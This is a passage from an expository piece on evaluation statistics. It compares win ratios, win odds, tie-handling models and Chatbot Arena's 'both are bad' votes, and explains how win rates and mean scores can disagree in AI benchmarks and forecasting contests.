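Marc Buyse proposed the net benefit in 2010, and Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio in 2012. Statisticians later added the win odds as a version of the win ratio that keeps the ties. Each measure is another way of writing one of the win rates above:

| | A against B | J against K | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | 3.5 | 2.0 | Decisive |
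| Win odds | 3.0 | 1.04 | Half-credit |
| Net benefit | 50 points | 2 points | Half-credit |

The decisive rate is the win ratio divided by one plus the win ratio. J's win ratio is 2, so its decisive rate is 2 / 3, or 66.7%. The same calculation turns the win odds into the half-credit rate. The net benefit is twice the difference between the half-credit rate and 50%, so for right-or-wrong cases it equals the difference in accuracy.

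The main objection to the win ratio is that it can make a rare benefit look large. A treatment with 2 wins, 1 loss and 97 ties has a win ratio of 2, and so does one with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties. The net benefit is 1 percentage point for the first and 30 for the second. Edgar Brunner and colleagues argued for the win odds in 2021 partly because the win ratio ignores ties.

The case for dropping ties is that their number may depend more on the trial than on the treatment. Suppose a short trial of a drug has 8 wins, 4 losses and 88 ties per 100 comparisons. A longer trial of the same drug gives more patients time to fall ill, and has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties. The win ratio is 2 in both trials, but the win odds rise from 1.08 to 1.5 and the net benefit from 4 points to 20. The win ratio isn't always this stable, because a drug's effect can grow or fade over time.

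AI benchmarks have the same problem when they contain many easy questions. If an evaluator adds 1,000 questions that both J and K get right, J still has 40 wins and 20 losses, so its decisive rate stays at 66.7%. Its half-credit rate falls from 51% to 50.5%, its strict rate falls from 4% to 2%, and its at-least-as-good rate rises from 98% to 99%. If the easy questions are padding, it is right to exclude them, as the decisive rate does. If they are typical of what users ask, most users would notice no difference between J and K, and the decisive rate doesn't show that.

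## What a tie says about two systems

The four rules in the last section treat all ties alike, but ties happen for different reasons. Two answers to a hard case can be equally good, the case can be so easy that almost any system would get it right, or both systems can fail. The judge may also be unable to tell which answer is better, or unwilling to choose.

Suppose an evaluator compares system S with T, and U with V, on 100 cases each, and then finds out the reason for every tie:

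| | S against T | U against V |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 20 | 20 |
| Losses | 10 | 10 |
| Ties: equally good answers to a demanding case | 35 | 5 |
| Ties: case too easy | 20 | 10 |
| Ties: both failed | 5 | 40 |
| Ties: judge couldn't or wouldn't decide | 10 | 15 |

S and U both have a half-credit win rate of 55%. Their strict, decisive and at-least-as-good rates are also the same, so the two pairs have equal win rates under any rule for counting ties. But S and T both give a good answer on at least 55 of their tied cases, so someone choosing between them could reasonably take the cheaper one. Someone choosing between U and V should probably look for a third system.

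The remedy for a tie also depends on its cause. If the cases were too easy, harder ones would separate the systems. If the judge could not decide, a better judge might. If the answers are equally good, there is no difference to find.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, an evaluator can at least separate ties where both systems were right from ties where both were wrong. J and K, from the last section, tied on 940 questions, with both right on 880 and both wrong on 60. This distinction is easy to lose. Scorio, a software package for ranking models, counts both kinds of result as ties.

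A tie can mean that two systems are equally good or that the judge couldn't decide between them, and these are hard to tell apart. Sood found that near-copies of a system tied with it most often, as systems of equal quality should, but the judge in that test also gave most answers the same score. A judge's instructions can also lead it to call a tie, as happened when Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to ignore citations.

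### Draws and easy questions

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are close in strength. Suppose one model has a rating of 1,100 and another 1,000, and each comparison can change a rating by up to 32 points. The first model's expected result is 64%, so a draw, which counts as 50%, lowers its rating by about 4.5 points and raises the second model's by the same amount. This adjustment makes little sense if the question was so easy that both models were bound to answer correctly, such as a request for the capital of France.

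Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ratings would be better without these adjustments. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 battles among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models with web search, and 30,000 among 17 models that can read images. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of each set.

They went through the battles in order and used the current ratings to predict each result before updating them. They predicted a draw when the two models' expected results were close enough. They used the first 5% of each dataset to set this threshold and the rest to measure accuracy. They then repeated the test without updating ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

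They tried four rating systems. Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry are the simplest, while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill also track how uncertain each rating is. The table shows the share of results predicted correctly on two of the datasets. The last column shows the average relative change over all three datasets, and includes a second measure of accuracy that doesn't allow draws as predictions.

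| Rating system | Search, with draw updates | Search, without | Images, with draw updates | Images, without | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% | +3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% | +1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% | +0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% | +0.5% |

The gains are small but appear in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Having fewer updates doesn't explain them, because skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues also varied the margin for predicting a draw and found that ratings without draw updates gave a better trade-off between predicting draws and predicting winners.

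GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 3,000 of the text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. This fits the idea that models tie when a question is very easy or has one right answer. Prompts with the highest subjectivity had fewer draws, and the other ratings made no significant difference.

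The effect is limited. If 35% of all battles are draws, a risk ratio of 1.37 implies that about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts are draws, so voters still picked a winner in about half of them.

### What better prediction doesn't prove

Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw is better evidence about the prompt than about whether the two models are equally able. Their prediction test shows that moving the models' ratings closer after every draw is a poor way to use draws, but a better method might still get useful information from them.

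For example, J and K's 940 ties are almost no evidence of which system is stronger, but they show that the next question will probably end in a tie too.

The results for TrueSkill also suggest that the method matters. TrueSkill is the only one of the four with a built-in allowance for draws, and it gained the least from ignoring them. On the search dataset, its accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points. Another possible reason for Elo's larger gain, according to Tang and colleagues, is that Elo doesn't track uncertainty.

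Their other main evidence is that ties were hardly related to how close two models' ratings were. Even in the 10% of battles with the widest rating gaps, the risk ratio for a tie was 0.89 to 0.96. But this is evidence against a link between ties and ability only if such a link would make the tie rate fall much faster than this as the gap widens, and predicting how fast it would fall requires a model of ties.

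### Models that give ties their own probability

The plain Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength, *s*, and predicts only wins and losses. Statisticians have extended it to ties in two main ways.

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold. In their model, a judge notices a difference in quality only if it is large enough, and otherwise calls a tie. The threshold appears as a number θ, which is at least 1:

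chance that *i* wins = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + θ*s*ⱼ)

chance that *j* wins = *s*ⱼ / (*s*ⱼ + θ*s*ᵢ)

chance of a tie = 1 − the other two

If θ is 1, there are no ties and the model becomes Bradley–Terry.

In 1970, Roger Davidson gave the tie its own weight, which depends on both strengths:

chance that *i* wins = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ + ν√(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ))

chance of a tie = ν√(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ + ν√(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ))

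Here ν sets how common ties are, and a ν of 0 gives Bradley–Terry again.

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that two equally strong systems will tie a third of the time. They differ when one system is stronger. If the strengths are 4 and 1, the square root in Davidson's formula is 2, and the stronger system wins 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 57.1%:

| Model | Stronger wins | Tie | Weaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
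| Bradley–Terry | 80.0% | – | 20.0% |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

In Davidson's model, the stronger system still wins four times as often as the weaker one. In Rao and Kupper's model, it wins six times as often, because the weaker system's wins tend to be narrow and the threshold turns a larger share of them into ties.

Davidson's model offers a check on the finding about rating gaps. If equally strong systems tie 35% of the time, the model predicts a tie rate of 34% for systems 100 Elo points apart, 32% at 200 points and 24% at 400. The rate at 200 points is about 0.90 times the rate for equal systems, which is within the range that Tang and colleagues found for their widest gaps. The model therefore also predicts a weak link between ties and rating gaps, unless the gaps are very large.

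The same model suggests why ignoring draws may cost so little. Suppose one system has 45 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses per 100 votes. In Davidson's model, if ν is known, the information that each vote gives about the gap in strength equals the variance of the points awarded (1, ½ or 0):

with ties: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × ¼ − 0.625² = 0.147

without ties: 0.65 × 0.692 × 0.308 = 0.138

In the second line, 0.65 is the share of decisive votes, and 0.692 and 0.308 are the two systems' shares of those votes. Dropping the ties loses about 6% of the information. A rating system could easily gain more than that by avoiding misleading adjustments after easy prompts.

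Both models use a single parameter to set how common ties are, so they predict the same tie rate for any two pairs with the same gap in strength. Real pairs vary more, since near-copies tie more often than systems that are equally good in different ways. A more general model can give each pair its own threshold. With strengths of 4 and 1, raising the threshold parameter θ from 2 to 4 in Rao and Kupper's model doubles the tie rate from 22% to 44%.

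With 55 systems, a separate threshold for every pair would require 1,485 estimates, and some pairs will have few votes. A compromise is to give each system one number and multiply two systems' numbers to get θ for the pair. With several numbers per system, the statistical model can also represent a pair that is unusually likely to tie. Adding numbers never worsens the fit to past votes, so a fair comparison tests how well each version predicts new ones.

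None of these models explains why a particular case was a tie, and each would fit S against T and U against V in the same way.

### "Both are bad" votes

Since April 2023, Chatbot Arena has had a "both are bad" button, which lets voters distinguish ties between two bad responses from other ties. Chen and colleagues found that, of the 1.8 million votes cast from then until August 2024, 18.7% were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

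In a simple model of the vote, each voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. In the running example, C scores 60 on every case and Z scores 10. A voter with a minimum of 50 would choose C all ten times, while a voter with a minimum of 70 would reject both answers all ten times. If each rejection counts as half a win, C's win rate against Z is 100% with the first voter and 50% with the second, although C is 50 points better on every case.

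The site keeps the two kinds of tie separate in its data. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site was called LMArena, describes a release of 140,000 conversations in which each vote has one of four outcomes: a win for either model, a tie or "both bad". If the user continues the conversation after voting, two new models take over, and the vote determines which previous answer each receives as context. After a win, both receive the winning answer. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the answer from its own side, so a conversation can continue from two answers the user has just rejected.

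Chen and colleagues count these votes as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same data release for researchers, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0. Another option is to leave out the "both bad" votes and split only the ordinary ties.

Suppose voters chose "both are bad" on the 40 cases where U and V both failed, and called the other 30 ties ordinary ones. The three methods give:

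| Treatment of "both are bad" | U's win rate | V's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Left out | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| A loss for both | 35.0% | 25.0% |

The first two methods hide the 40 failures. The third lowers both figures, which shows the reader that something is wrong, but the result is no longer purely a comparison, so U's win rate of 35% doesn't mean that V is better.

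"Both are bad" votes contain information about quality. Among the pairs of unchanged models that Chen and colleagues studied, they made up 20.4% of votes on the weakest third and 14.5% on the strongest third. Splitting each vote evenly between the two models discards this information, because two excellent models and two poor ones both end up level.

Counting every tie, including "both are bad" votes, as half a win for each system can shrink a rating gap even when nobody's preferences between the systems have changed. Chen and colleagues found that as voters became harder to please, "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger model in one pair won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and the pair's share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. If that rise cut the share of votes with a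 winner from 70% to 56% and the 66.5% stayed the same, the stronger model's half-credit win rate would fall from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead would shrink from about 82 rating points to 65.

Excluding ties and "both are bad" votes probably has little effect on the order of the models. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the ratings without them, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals.

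The share of "both are bad" votes isn't a stable measure of quality either. It was 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month. To correct a model's share for harsher voting, Chen and colleagues estimated the change in standards from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting that change reduced the average monthly rise in a model's share from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

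"Both are bad" votes also complicate the results about easy prompts. Tang and colleagues don't say whether their draws include these votes, but the draws probably do. They made up 30% to 40% of the data. In Chen and colleagues' data, ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 35.7%, about twice the share of ordinary ties alone. If Tang and colleagues' draws do include both kinds of vote, nearly half of them may be cases where the user thought both models had failed. Harder prompts could produce fewer ordinary ties but more "both are bad" votes, which might be why most difficulty ratings made no difference to the overall draw rate.

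### How Arena counts ties now

Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes feed a Bradley–Terry rating, but not how a tie or a "both are bad" vote is counted. The ranking software that LMArena released as the code behind its leaderboards uses Bradley–Terry with optional terms for features such as style. Bradley–Terry has no separate outcome for a tie, so tied votes have to be either split between the two models or dropped. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's 2023 method counted a draw as both a win and a loss, which amounts to splitting it.

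Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists no change to the treatment of "both are bad" votes between late April and late October 2026, but it describes a new source of votes without ties. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and the votes have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. Users can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so every remaining vote has a winner.

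Users may skip a vote because they consider the answers tied, reject both or aren't interested. Suppose one model gets 45% wins, 35% ties and 20% losses in ordinary battles, and users in the new battles have the same opinions but skip whenever they would have voted for a tie. If ties count as half a win, the model's win rate is 62.5% in the ordinary battles and 69.2% in the new ones, equivalent to leads of 89 and 141 rating points. Its lead in the combined ratings therefore depends partly on how many votes come from each source. Arena corrects the new votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the earlier replies, but neither correction accounts for the missing ties.

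Arena also calls two models tied in rank when the ranges of ranks they could plausibly hold overlap. This depends on the uncertainty in their ratings, not on how often voters called a tie between them.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable. A demanding voter could then choose C over Z all ten times and still call both answers unacceptable every time.

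## Win rates compared with mean scores

When two systems answer the same case, the difference between their scores has a sign, which shows who did better, and a size, which shows by how much. A win rate keeps the sign and drops the size. A mean keeps the size as well. In the running example, A and B differ like this:

| Cases | A's score minus B's | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | +2 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
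| 9 and 10 | −60 | −1 |
| Average over the ten cases | −10.6 | +0.5 |

The average difference of −10.6 is A's mean score, 69.4, minus B's, 80. The average sign of 0.5 gives A a half-credit win rate of ½ + ½ × 0.5 = 75%. A is therefore well ahead on win rate despite being well behind on mean score.

The mean difference can also be written in terms of wins and losses:

mean difference = share of wins × average winning margin − share of losses × average losing margin

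A's mean score difference is 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 × 60 = −10.6 points. The win rate leaves out the average sizes of A's wins (2 points) and losses (60 points). A has 3.5 times as many wins as losses, so it would lead on the mean if its average loss were under 7 points, or 3.5 times its average win, but its average loss is 30 times its average win.

When every answer is either right or wrong, every win is by one point, so the win rate and the mean score always favour the same system. On a scale from 0 to 100, margins can vary, so a system that wins 75% of cases and never ties could have a mean lead anywhere between −25 and 75 points.

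### When the two must agree

If there are no ties, a win rate above 50% means that the median difference in scores is positive. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, their median equals their mean, so a system with a higher mean score can't have a win rate below 50%. It can have a win rate of exactly 50%, for example if it wins half its cases by 12 points and loses the other half by 8.

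If the differences follow a normal distribution, the mean difference μ and the standard deviation of the differences σ determine the win rate:

win rate = Φ(μ / σ)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A mean lead of 3 points gives these win rates:

| Standard deviation of the differences | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 84% |
| 12 points | 60% |
| 30 points | 54% |

The standard deviation of the score differences, σ, depends partly on whether the two systems do well and badly on the same cases. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one system leads by 3 on average. If their scores are unrelated, σ is about 14.1 and the leader wins 58% of cases. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, σ is about 4.5 and the leader wins 75%. The mean lead is the same in both situations, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a bigger gap in quality.

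The differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 24.7 points. If they were normally distributed, A's win rate would be Φ(−10.6 / 24.7), or 33%, instead of 75%. The formula's estimate is far too low because A's many small wins and few large losses strongly skew the distribution.

A system whose mean lead is larger than the standard deviation of the score differences always has a win rate above 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. B's lead of 10.6 points is well below the standard deviation of 24.7, so the two measures can disagree.

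### Why exaggerated forecasts win

A forecaster can deliberately accept a few large losses in exchange for many small wins. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. One forecaster says 90%, and a rival says 100%. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

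| | Chance | Squared error of the 90% forecast | Squared error of the 100% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 90% | 0.01 | 0 |
| It doesn't happen | 10% | 0.81 | 1 |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The rival is closer whenever the event happens, and so has a win rate of 90%, but the honest forecaster has the better expected score. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *y*:

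expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*y* − *p*)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for forecasting something other than the true chance. This penalty is 0.01 for a forecast of 100% but only 0.0001 for a forecast of 91%, which still beats the honest forecast of 90% nine times out of ten.

Asking more questions helps the mean identify the better forecaster, but it doesn't help the win rate. Suppose all the events are independent and have a 90% chance. The honest forecaster gets the better average Brier score if more than 5% of the events fail to happen:

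| Number of questions | Chance that the honest forecaster has the better Brier score | Honest forecaster's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 94% | 10% |

### The incentive in forecasting contests

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain why forecasters lose this incentive to be honest when only the one with the best score wins a prize. In their example, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first instead reports a number above 90% and the second stays honest, the first wins whenever the event happens,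 which that forecaster considers 80% likely.

In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed a similar game in which two forecasters each wanted both a good score and the bonus for being the best. The forecasters typically gained by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believed. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) found that this incentive persists in larger contests, although forecasters stay roughly truthful under some conditions.

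People do act on it. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Landgraf told Kaggle that the method was to model both the games and the other competitors' submissions, then search for the forecast most likely to finish in the top five.

These contests usually rank forecasters by total score, so having many questions offers some protection against exaggeration. A per-question win rate removes that protection because it makes every question a separate contest.

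Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is ½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score), where a score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example with the 90% event, the honest forecaster has a 49.5% chance if the event happens and a 59.5% chance if it doesn't, for an overall chance of 50.5%. The rival's nine narrow wins no longer outweigh the one large loss, because the chance of winning now depends on how far apart the scores are.

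Benchmarks for AI forecasters can reward overconfidence even when they use average scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a dataset in which many questions depend on who wins the 2024 US election. A good forecaster would allow for both results, but one that treated a single result as certain would have a better chance of finishing first. If an evaluator tests many models with different biases, the top one has probably benefited from overconfidence. The paper leaves open whether language models behave this way, since their forecasts aren't very consistent, and recommends testing them on several separate periods.

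### Overconfident classifiers and products that rarely sell

Levtsov and Ustalov found the same effect in programs that weren't designed to exploit it. They compared nine programs that detect toxic comments. Each program gives a comment a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and the one closer to the correct label wins the comparison. XGBoost output only 0 or 1. It had the lowest accuracy of the nine, 75.4%, but the highest Bradley–Terry score, because an output such as 0.95 always loses to a correct output of 1. The two most accurate programs, both at 89.5%, ranked fifth and sixth by Bradley–Terry score. The rank correlation between accuracy and Bradley–Terry score was −0.23.

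When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every program's answers to 0 or 1, 88% of comparisons became ties, XGBoost fell to last place, and the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.93. The "correct" labels came from a majority vote of the nine programs, so the accuracy figures are only approximate, but that doesn't explain such a large reversal. They recommend pairwise comparison only for programs whose outputs cover a similar range.

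Rounding doesn't always help, however. On a second task, sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, rounding reduced the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69. It also changed how many answers counted as correct and moved one classifier from fifth place to first in accuracy.

Business forecasters have long counted wins too. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes "Percentage Better", which measures how often a method beats a simple benchmark. The organisers of the M3 forecasting competition, who published their results in 2000, used this measure. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) shows how a similar measure can go wrong. It compared three methods of forecasting demand for products that rarely sell, and counted how often each had the smallest error. One method got 100% and the other two 0%, because demand was almost always zero and only that method forecast zero.

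For example, suppose a shop sells 10 units of a spare part in one week out of ten and none in the other weeks. A forecast of 0 every week beats a forecast of 1, the true average, in nine of the ten weeks, but a shop that relied on the forecast of 0 would never stock the part. Whether averaging the errors solves this problem depends on how error is measured. The forecast of 1 has the lower mean squared error (9 compared with 10), but the forecast of 0 has the lower mean absolute error (1.0 compared with 1.8).

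### Scores on different scales

The best argument for win rates is that some scores shouldn't be averaged at all. Suppose two models, L and M, make forecasts for three tasks, and lower errors are better:

| Task | L's error | M's error |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand (megawatts) | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hospital admissions (patients) | 12 | 10 |
| Life expectancy (years) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 304.2 | 336.8 |

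L has the lower mean error only because electricity demand has the largest numbers. If the evaluator measured demand in gigawatts, the mean errors would be 4.5 for L and 3.8 for M, and M would be ahead. M wins two of the three tasks whichever unit the evaluator uses.

Even when all the scores have the same range, the datasets with the largest gaps can dominate the mean, as they did on HELM's newer leaderboard. With a win rate, every dataset has the same influence, but that isn't always an advantage, because the largest gap may be the only one users would notice.

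A win rate isn't the only way to combine different units. Shchur and colleagues also report a *skill score*, which compares a model's error on each task with that of a fixed baseline:

skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / baseline's error)

Their baseline, Seasonal Naive, repeats the values from the previous season. A skill score of 0 means the model's errors are typically as large as the baseline's, and the highest score in their test, 47.3%, means they are about 47% smaller. With a geometric mean, an error half as large as the baseline's on one task cancels out an error twice as large on another. If M were the baseline in the example above, L's ratios would be 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2, and its skill score would be −9%. This agrees with the win rate and also shows how far L is behind.

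Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one disastrous task can't dominate the geometric mean. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, a single ratio of 100 raises the mean by less than 5%. As long as no ratio reaches a limit, changing the baseline changes the scores but not the ranking. With win rates against a baseline, the ranking can change too. The main restriction is that ratios make sense only for scores with a meaningful zero, such as the size of an error, and not for style ratings, where a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2.

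The results for AutoETS, a statistical model, show why an evaluator might want both the skill score and the average win rate. On forecasts that give a range of possible values, AutoETS had an average win rate of 33.0%, well above Seasonal Naive's 19.6%. But its skill score was −26.8%, which means its errors were typically about 27% larger than Seasonal Naive's. A model would get the same skill score if its errors were 10% smaller than Seasonal Naive's on 90 tasks and about 28 times as large on another 10.

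AutoETS did much better when it only had to predict a single value, with a skill score of 2.3%. Its average win rate in that test was 33.1%, almost the same as before, so the win rates alone don't show how poor its ranges were.

### A forecasting system ranked by wins

Different units are also the reason for the ranking method in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 23 combinations of language models and agent software on forecasting questions about events that hadn't happened yet. The study used a Brier score for multiple-choice questions and an interval score for numerical ones. The interval score penalises a forecast for giving a wide range and for missing the true value. It is in the same unit as the answer, such as kilograms for a weightlifting final, so the study didn't average it across questions.

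The published ratings come from comparing every pair of systems on each question, with a tie counted as half a win for each system. A Bradley–Terry model was fitted to these comparisons, with equal weight for the two kinds of question. A system's published rating is its expected win rate against an opponent of average strength.

Their own agent, Branchus, had the highest rating with each of the four language models they tested. With one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average scores favour a rival called MAS:

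| System | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Relative interval score (lower is better) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchus | 71.9% | 0.341 | 0.835 | 56.4 |
| MAS | 72.7% | 0.340 | 0.823 | 55.9 |

The differences are tiny, so the two systems are probably about equally good. Branchus with Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. It had the best Brier score of all 23 systems but came ninth, and three of the systems above it had worse averages on both kinds of question.

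The ratings also limit the effect of very large errors. MiroFlow, another rival, had a relative interval score of 4.152 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while no other system scored above 1.106. Its rating of 40.7 was the lowest, but by less than a point.

This method counts each multiple-choice question as a separate win or loss, so it could reward exaggerated forecasts in the way described above. Chen and colleagues publish average Brier scores next to the ratings, so readers can check whether a highly rated system gives poor probabilities.

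### Outliers

A few extreme scores can have a large effect on a mean. Levtsov and Ustalov measured this effect by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs of six text-writing systems, then ranking the damaged versions together with the originals.

Damaging the output of one system, MICE, raised its average edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn its text into the reference text) from 230 to 384. The original had ranked second of the six, but the damaged version was worse than all six originals. The Bradley–Terry score fell only from 0.093 to 0.077, which still put the damaged version ahead of three of the originals.

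Neither result is clearly right. The edit distance rose by about 3,100 characters for each damaged output, but a reader doesn't care whether an unusable text has 300 or 3,000 characters of rubbish in it, so in that sense the mean overstates the problem. One unusable text in 20 is still serious if nobody checks the texts before they go out, yet it barely changes the win rate.

A mean can also be less sensitive to outliers if the score is bounded. Levtsov and Ustalov measured the same texts with chrF, which scores each text from 0 to 100 for its overlap with the reference, and MICE's average fell only from 73.7 to 72.2. An evaluator worried about extreme values can use a bounded score, or a bounded ratio like the one in the skill score, and still take some account of the size of differences. Levtsov and Ustalov suggest filtering out extreme cases or using more than one measure.

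### Scores that aren't true quantities

A grader's marks may show which answer is better without showing how much better it is. Suppose a more lenient grader puts the answers in the running example in the same order, but gives 70 instead of 10, 74 instead of 20, and 76 instead of 60. The 80s and 82s are unchanged. Every win rate stays the same, but A's mean rises from 69.4 to 80.2 while B's stays at 80, so A now leads on both measures.

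If the two sets of marks are equally reasonable, B's original lead on the mean came only from the choice of marking scale. This is a concern with AI judges, which often rank answers better than they score them. But if A's two worst answers were dangerous, the lenient marks are wrong, and the first grader's 60-point gap was the most important information in the table.

A win rate doesn't avoid the question of how much each difference matters, because treating all wins as equally important is also an assumption.

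### The theoretical case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the strongest theoretical argument for win rates. They study language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The data consist of prompts, two answers to each prompt, and a record of which answer someone preferred. They ask which ways of evaluating a model against an opponent use only the information in such data, and they set two conditions:

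1. If there is only one prompt, and each model always gives the same answer, the evaluation must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's answer.
2. Prompts and answers must count in proportion to how often they occur. If 30% of prompts are about cooking, for example, the result on cooking prompts must have a weight of 30%. The same applies to the answers that the model and its opponent give.

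The first condition fixes the evaluation for any single pair of answers. The second means that the evaluation of a whole model is a weighted average over all such pairs. Together they leave only one form:

evaluation = average of *h*(chance that people prefer the model's answer)

Here *h* can be any strictly increasing function. If *h* leaves the chance unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the general version an *h*-win rate and conclude that it should be the basis for understanding all preference learning.

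The proof is sound, but it doesn't settle the choice between win rates and means, because *h* can make size matter again. Suppose people prefer a model's answer 60% of the time on nine prompts and 1% of the time on a tenth. Its ordinary win rate is 54.1%, so it beats its opponent. If *h* is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for an even match, its value is 0.41 on each of the nine prompts and −4.60 on the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the opponent is ahead.

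Zhang and Ranganath point out that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this choice of *h* makes the evaluation equal to a system's average reward, which is a mean score, minus a constant that depends on the opponent. The theorem therefore allows both the ordinary win rate and, under that assumption, a mean score. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under Bradley–Terry, every choice of *h* has the same ideal model. This result is useful for training a model, but less so for evaluation, which usually compares two imperfect models.

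The theorem is also limited to evaluations based on preference data alone. Everyone might prefer a correct recipe both to one with slightly too much salt and to one that causes food poisoning. The correct recipe's win rate would be 100% in both comparisons, so the data can't show that the second difference is much larger. An evaluator who also knows how many people became ill has information that the theorem doesn't cover.

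### How often the rankings differ

In most published comparisons, win rates and mean scores produce similar rankings. Hariri and colleagues, whose test of 72 ranking methods on maths problems is described in the section on ties, used Kendall's correlation to measure agreement between rankings. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The average correlation with the accuracy ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95 on the four problem sets. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a correlation of 0.94 means that about six pairs are in a different order. The lowest correlation for any method on any set was 0.68, which means that about 30 pairs are in a different order.

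Not all of the methods were based on wins, and every answer was graded as either right or wrong, which makes agreement much more likely. Methods that gave harder problems more weight agreed less, because they count some wins more than others.

The number of attempts affected the ranking more than the typical choice of method did. On the hardest problem set, the ranking by average accuracy from one attempt per problem correlated at only 0.79 with the ranking from all 80 attempts, equivalent to reversing about 20 pairs of systems.

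The forecasting results of Shchur and colleagues are a harder test because forecast errors can be any size. Among their 21 models, the average win rate and the skill score put 198 of the 210 pairs in the same order for forecasts that give a range, and 203 for forecasts of a single value. Seven of the 12 disagreements on range forecasts involve one of two models, AutoETS in three cases and a combination of statistical models in the other four.

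Two measures can agree closely over a whole leaderboard and still disagree on an important case, because most pairs of models are so far apart that any reasonable measure would put them in the same order. The choice of measure matters most for two close competitors, and for a model like XGBoost or AutoETS that behaves differently from the rest. An evaluator who has scores can find such models by reporting the average winning and losing margins next to each win rate. Against B, A's average winning margin is 2 points and its average losing margin is 60 points.

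### Why machine translation went back to scores

The WMT translation campaigns switched from grades to rankings in 2007 but later returned to scores. After a trial in 2016, they made *direct assessment* their official method in 2017. An annotator sees one machine translation next to a human one and uses a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well it expresses the same meaning. Each system's result is based on its average rating.

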